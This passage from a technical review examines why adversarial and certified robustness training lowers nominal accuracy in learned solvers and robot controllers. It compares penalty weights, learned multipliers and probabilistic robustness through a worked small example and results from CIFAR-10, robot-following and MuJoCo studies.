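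They also do not establish what causes the loss in nominal accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to a lack of capacity, but using a single network with more than three times as many parameters reduced the increase in the gap by only about a seventh. Plain adversarial training also leaves ordinary instances out of the training data, which could explain much of the loss whatever the network's size.

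### How expressive is expressive enough?

A large enough network could store the answer to every formula of a fixed size, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with that size. A network whose size grows only polynomially does a polynomial amount of computation, so if such networks answered every formula correctly and someone could construct them efficiently, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A universal satisfiability solver that is both accurate and robust would therefore probably have to be impractically large.

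The theorem requires the network to be right only on the instances that occur and on their altered versions, which may be much easier than the general problem. Geisler and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster that an efficient generator of labelled instances covers only a strictly easier subproblem. A network could thus be accurate and robust around its training data and still fail elsewhere. A larger perturbation set includes more of the hard instances, so robustness to stronger attacks should reduce nominal accuracy more. This may be why NeuroSAT benefited from mild attacks in training but got worse with stronger ones.

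Other problems are easier. When stops lie on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest, so NP-hardness rules out moderately sized networks that route perfectly but still allows ones that come very close. DC-OPF isn't NP-hard. If every demand has a single optimal dispatch, that dispatch is a piecewise linear function of demand, and a finite ReLU network can reproduce it exactly, although the function may have an enormous number of pieces.

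### Separating capacity from safety margin

In the small problem, the nominal accuracy lost to robustness depends on the predictor's capacity. The table compares straight-line predictors with predictors made of two straight pieces that meet at θ = 0.5. Extra cost is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the optimum of 0.333.

| Predictor | Root-mean-square error | Worst shortfall | Extra cost |
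|---|---|---|---|
| Line, least squares: θ − 1/6 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Line, smallest worst error: θ − 1/8 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Line, cheapest always feasible: θ | 0.183 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Two pieces, least squares | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Two pieces, cheapest always feasible | 0.046 | 0 | 0.042 |

The lines show a trade-off even though every training answer here is correct, because a straight line can't follow a curve. Reducing the worst error from 0.167 to 0.125 raises the root-mean-square error from 0.075 to 0.085. Requiring feasibility everywhere reduces accuracy much more, because a feasible line must be at least 0 at θ = 0 and at least 1 at θ = 1, so its average can't be below 0.5.

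The feasible two-piece predictor joins the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1). It never drops below the curve, and its extra cost is a quarter of the feasible line's. Its error is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for the most accurate predictor of the same shape, and this difference is the accuracy lost to robustness. Comparing it with the least-squares line would hide that loss, because the feasible two-piece predictor is more accurate than that line.

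With n equal pieces, the lowest-cost feasible predictor has an extra cost of 1/(6n²). Its root-mean-square error is always √6, or about 2.4, times that of the least-squares fit with the same joints. More capacity therefore brings the extra cost closer to zero, in line with Geisler and colleagues' argument, but no finite size removes it entirely. Capacity may help much less when there are many inputs, because the number of pieces needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

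Separately, a safety margin of η raises the average cost of either least-squares fit by η. Each fit needs a margin equal to its worst shortfall in the table. If the two-piece fit used the line's margin, it would have the same average cost as the line, wasting its extra capacity.

### A fixed penalty weight

The usual way to balance nominal accuracy against robustness is to put a weight λ, chosen before training, on the worst-case term in the loss. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, Giraud and colleagues, and Sambharya and colleagues all do this.

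The right weight λ depends on the network. In the small problem, with squared error as the ordinary loss, the line becomes feasible everywhere at λ = 1/3, and the two-piece predictor does so at λ = 1/12. Training the line at λ = 1/12 gives θ − 1/8, which still falls short by up to 1/8.

Too large a penalty weight does no harm in this problem, because the penalty is zero once every answer is feasible. But if the penalty uses a loose certified bound, it may stay positive even when the network has no violations. Too large a weight then keeps changing the network and reduces its accuracy.

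### A learned multiplier

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, let the user choose a limit instead of a weight. They look for the most robust network among those whose ordinary loss is at most τ:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{\theta'\in P(\theta)}\ell(w,\theta')\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(w,\theta)\big]\le\tau.$$

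A multiplier ν enforces the limit. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Alter the training inputs by gradient ascent with added random noise.
2. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs plus ν times the loss on the ordinary ones.
3. Replace ν with max{ν + η(ordinary loss − τ), 0}, where η is a small step size.

Early in training the ordinary loss is above the limit τ, so ν grows and ordinary inputs count for more. Once the network meets the limit, ν shrinks and training concentrates on robustness. The final value of ν measures how strongly robustness conflicts with keeping the ordinary loss within the limit. If the limit in the small problem is a root-mean-square error of 0.085, minimising the worst shortfall gives the line θ − 1/8 with ν = 12. The two-piece predictor can be feasible everywhere while staying well within the same limit, so its ν is zero.

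Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images, where relaxing τ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.0% to 82.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 48.4% to 51.7%. They conclude that updating the multiplier ν is essential, because no fixed weight reached the best result under attack. But the learned multiplier had an advantage only in the more robust settings. With τ = 0.5, it did worse on both measures than a fixed weight of 0.1, which gave 86.4% ordinary accuracy and 49.5% under attack.

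A grid operator would probably want the reverse problem, with a limit on the worst violation and the ordinary loss as the objective:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(w,\theta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\theta\in\Theta}v(\hat x(\theta),\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0, the multiplier would settle at 1/3 for the line and 1/12 for the two-piece predictor without tuning. Zhao and colleagues retrain until a certificate confirms feasibility, but they keep the weights in the loss fixed. Hadou and Ribeiro adjust the weights while training an unrolled solver, but their constraints require average progress at each layer rather than robustness to an attack.

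### Robustness to most perturbations

A user can also ask for less protection. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw perturbations at random and ignore the worst share ρ of them. The maximum loss becomes the smallest u that satisfies

$$\Pr_{\theta'}\big[\ell(w,\theta')\le u\big]\ge 1-\rho.$$

This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so training uses an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share ρ:

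$$\min_\alpha\;\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\max\{\ell(w,\theta')-\alpha,\,0\}\big]\Big\}.$$

At ρ = 1 this is the average loss under random perturbations, and as ρ approaches zero it approaches the worst-case loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the middle column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies at least 99% of its random perturbations correctly.

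| Training | Ordinary images | Robust to 99% of perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Robust to most perturbations | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The method keeps almost all of the nominal accuracy and gives the best protection against random changes, but none against a deliberate attack. It loses little accuracy because, in many dimensions, a random perturbation rarely points in the most harmful direction. For a simple classification problem in d dimensions, the 2022 paper proves that the accuracy lost to this kind of robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any ρ above zero, while the loss from full robustness need not shrink.

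For the same reason, the method would be a poor safeguard for a power grid with 99 independent loads. The demands that cause the worst violations occupy a tiny part of the domain, so training could ignore nearly all of them even at a very small ρ. The method would suit a user who worries more about common disturbances than rare or malicious ones. Robey and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. Ranjan and colleagues used the most similar objective tried on learned solvers. It also lies between the average and the worst case, but it lets an adversary shift the whole training distribution by a limited amount.

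### Robots that learned to be too careful

Robot experiments show which behaviours can suffer when robust training lowers accuracy. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot to follow a person from about a metre away. A network turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands. The researchers added a certified bound to the loss, with a fixed weight, to prove that the network would never command forward motion with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead. They tried three increasingly strict requirements.

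Validation accuracy fell from 84.7% with no robustness requirement to 76.8%, 73.4% and 53.2% under the three requirements. The networks with these requirements passed five, four and none of the seven driving tests, respectively. The ordinary network passed all seven, but an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away.

Under the two milder requirements, the robot failed only while moving forward, close to the situations the requirements covered. The always-feasible line in the small problem has a similar side effect. It removes violations at the two ends of the domain but triples the error in the middle, to 0.25, compared with the least-squares line.

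In their 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested 456 models to see whether larger networks and newer training methods would help. Increasing the laser network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised its accuracy under the middle requirement from 76.3% to 78.5%. Accuracy with ordinary training rose just as much, so the gap stayed at about seven percentage points.

Results were more encouraging on a second task, recognising hand gestures. For the largest network, with 304 million parameters, one form of adversarial training raised accuracy on new images from 85.9% to 88.9%, and accuracy under attack from 21% to 90%. Lechner and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training does more harm than good, partly because a much smaller network trained without it reached 94.1% on new images. That comparison is fair for choosing a robot controller, but it doesn't show that robustness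 made the large network less accurate.

These findings transfer best to Giraud and colleagues' AC-OPF networks, which also have certified bounds in the training loss. In both cases, part of the drop in nominal accuracy may come from loose bounds rather than from robustness. The size of the drop is unlikely to carry over. The laser network learned from only 2,705 examples, whereas a learned solver can train on as many instances as its designers can generate. A robot's mistakes also affect its later inputs, while a learned solver usually handles each instance separately and can have its answer checked before use.

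### When the training gets stuck

A trade-off between nominal performance and robustness can appear even if one solution is best for both. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robots that learn by trial and error and face an attacker who falsifies their observations. The underlying theory assumes that the attacker can only make changes that leave the best action the same, which resembles Geisler and colleagues' condition on answers. Under this assumption, the same policy is optimal with and without the attacker.

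Training against the strongest attacker cut ordinary returns by 32% to 72%. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary return, then the lowest return across six kinds of attack. Higher returns are better.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | Weaker attacker plus ordinary objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
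| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Li and colleagues blame the lower nominal accuracy on the path that training takes. A strong attacker sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy, and some of these policies lie between the starting point and the best policy. Gradient ascent can't get past these low scores, so it stops at a policy that is robust but poor. In an example with two states, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at such a policy.

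One remedy is to train against an attacker that tries to change the robot's behaviour as much as possible, rather than one that tries to minimise its return. With some ordinary training mixed in, this gave higher returns without an attack than ordinary training alone on two robots, and came within 7% on the other two. On all four, it also gave higher worst-case returns than training against the strongest attacker. Most of the loss in returns without an attack therefore came from the training method rather than from an unavoidable conflict between robustness and normal performance.

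This explanation could also apply to routing networks, which learn by following the gradient of an expected reward too. It would help to explain why a larger network barely reduced the loss that Zhou and colleagues observed. But a routing attack changes the problem itself rather than the solver's observation of it. Zhou and colleagues' attack also took only one gradient step, so it may have been too weak to create such valleys. Training the same routing network against attacks of several strengths, with a fixed mix of ordinary and attacked instances, would help to separate these causes.

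The evidence applies less directly to OPF networks, which learn mainly from solved examples. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis already take a similar precaution by training for ordinary accuracy before adding the worst-case term, as do Giraud and colleagues.
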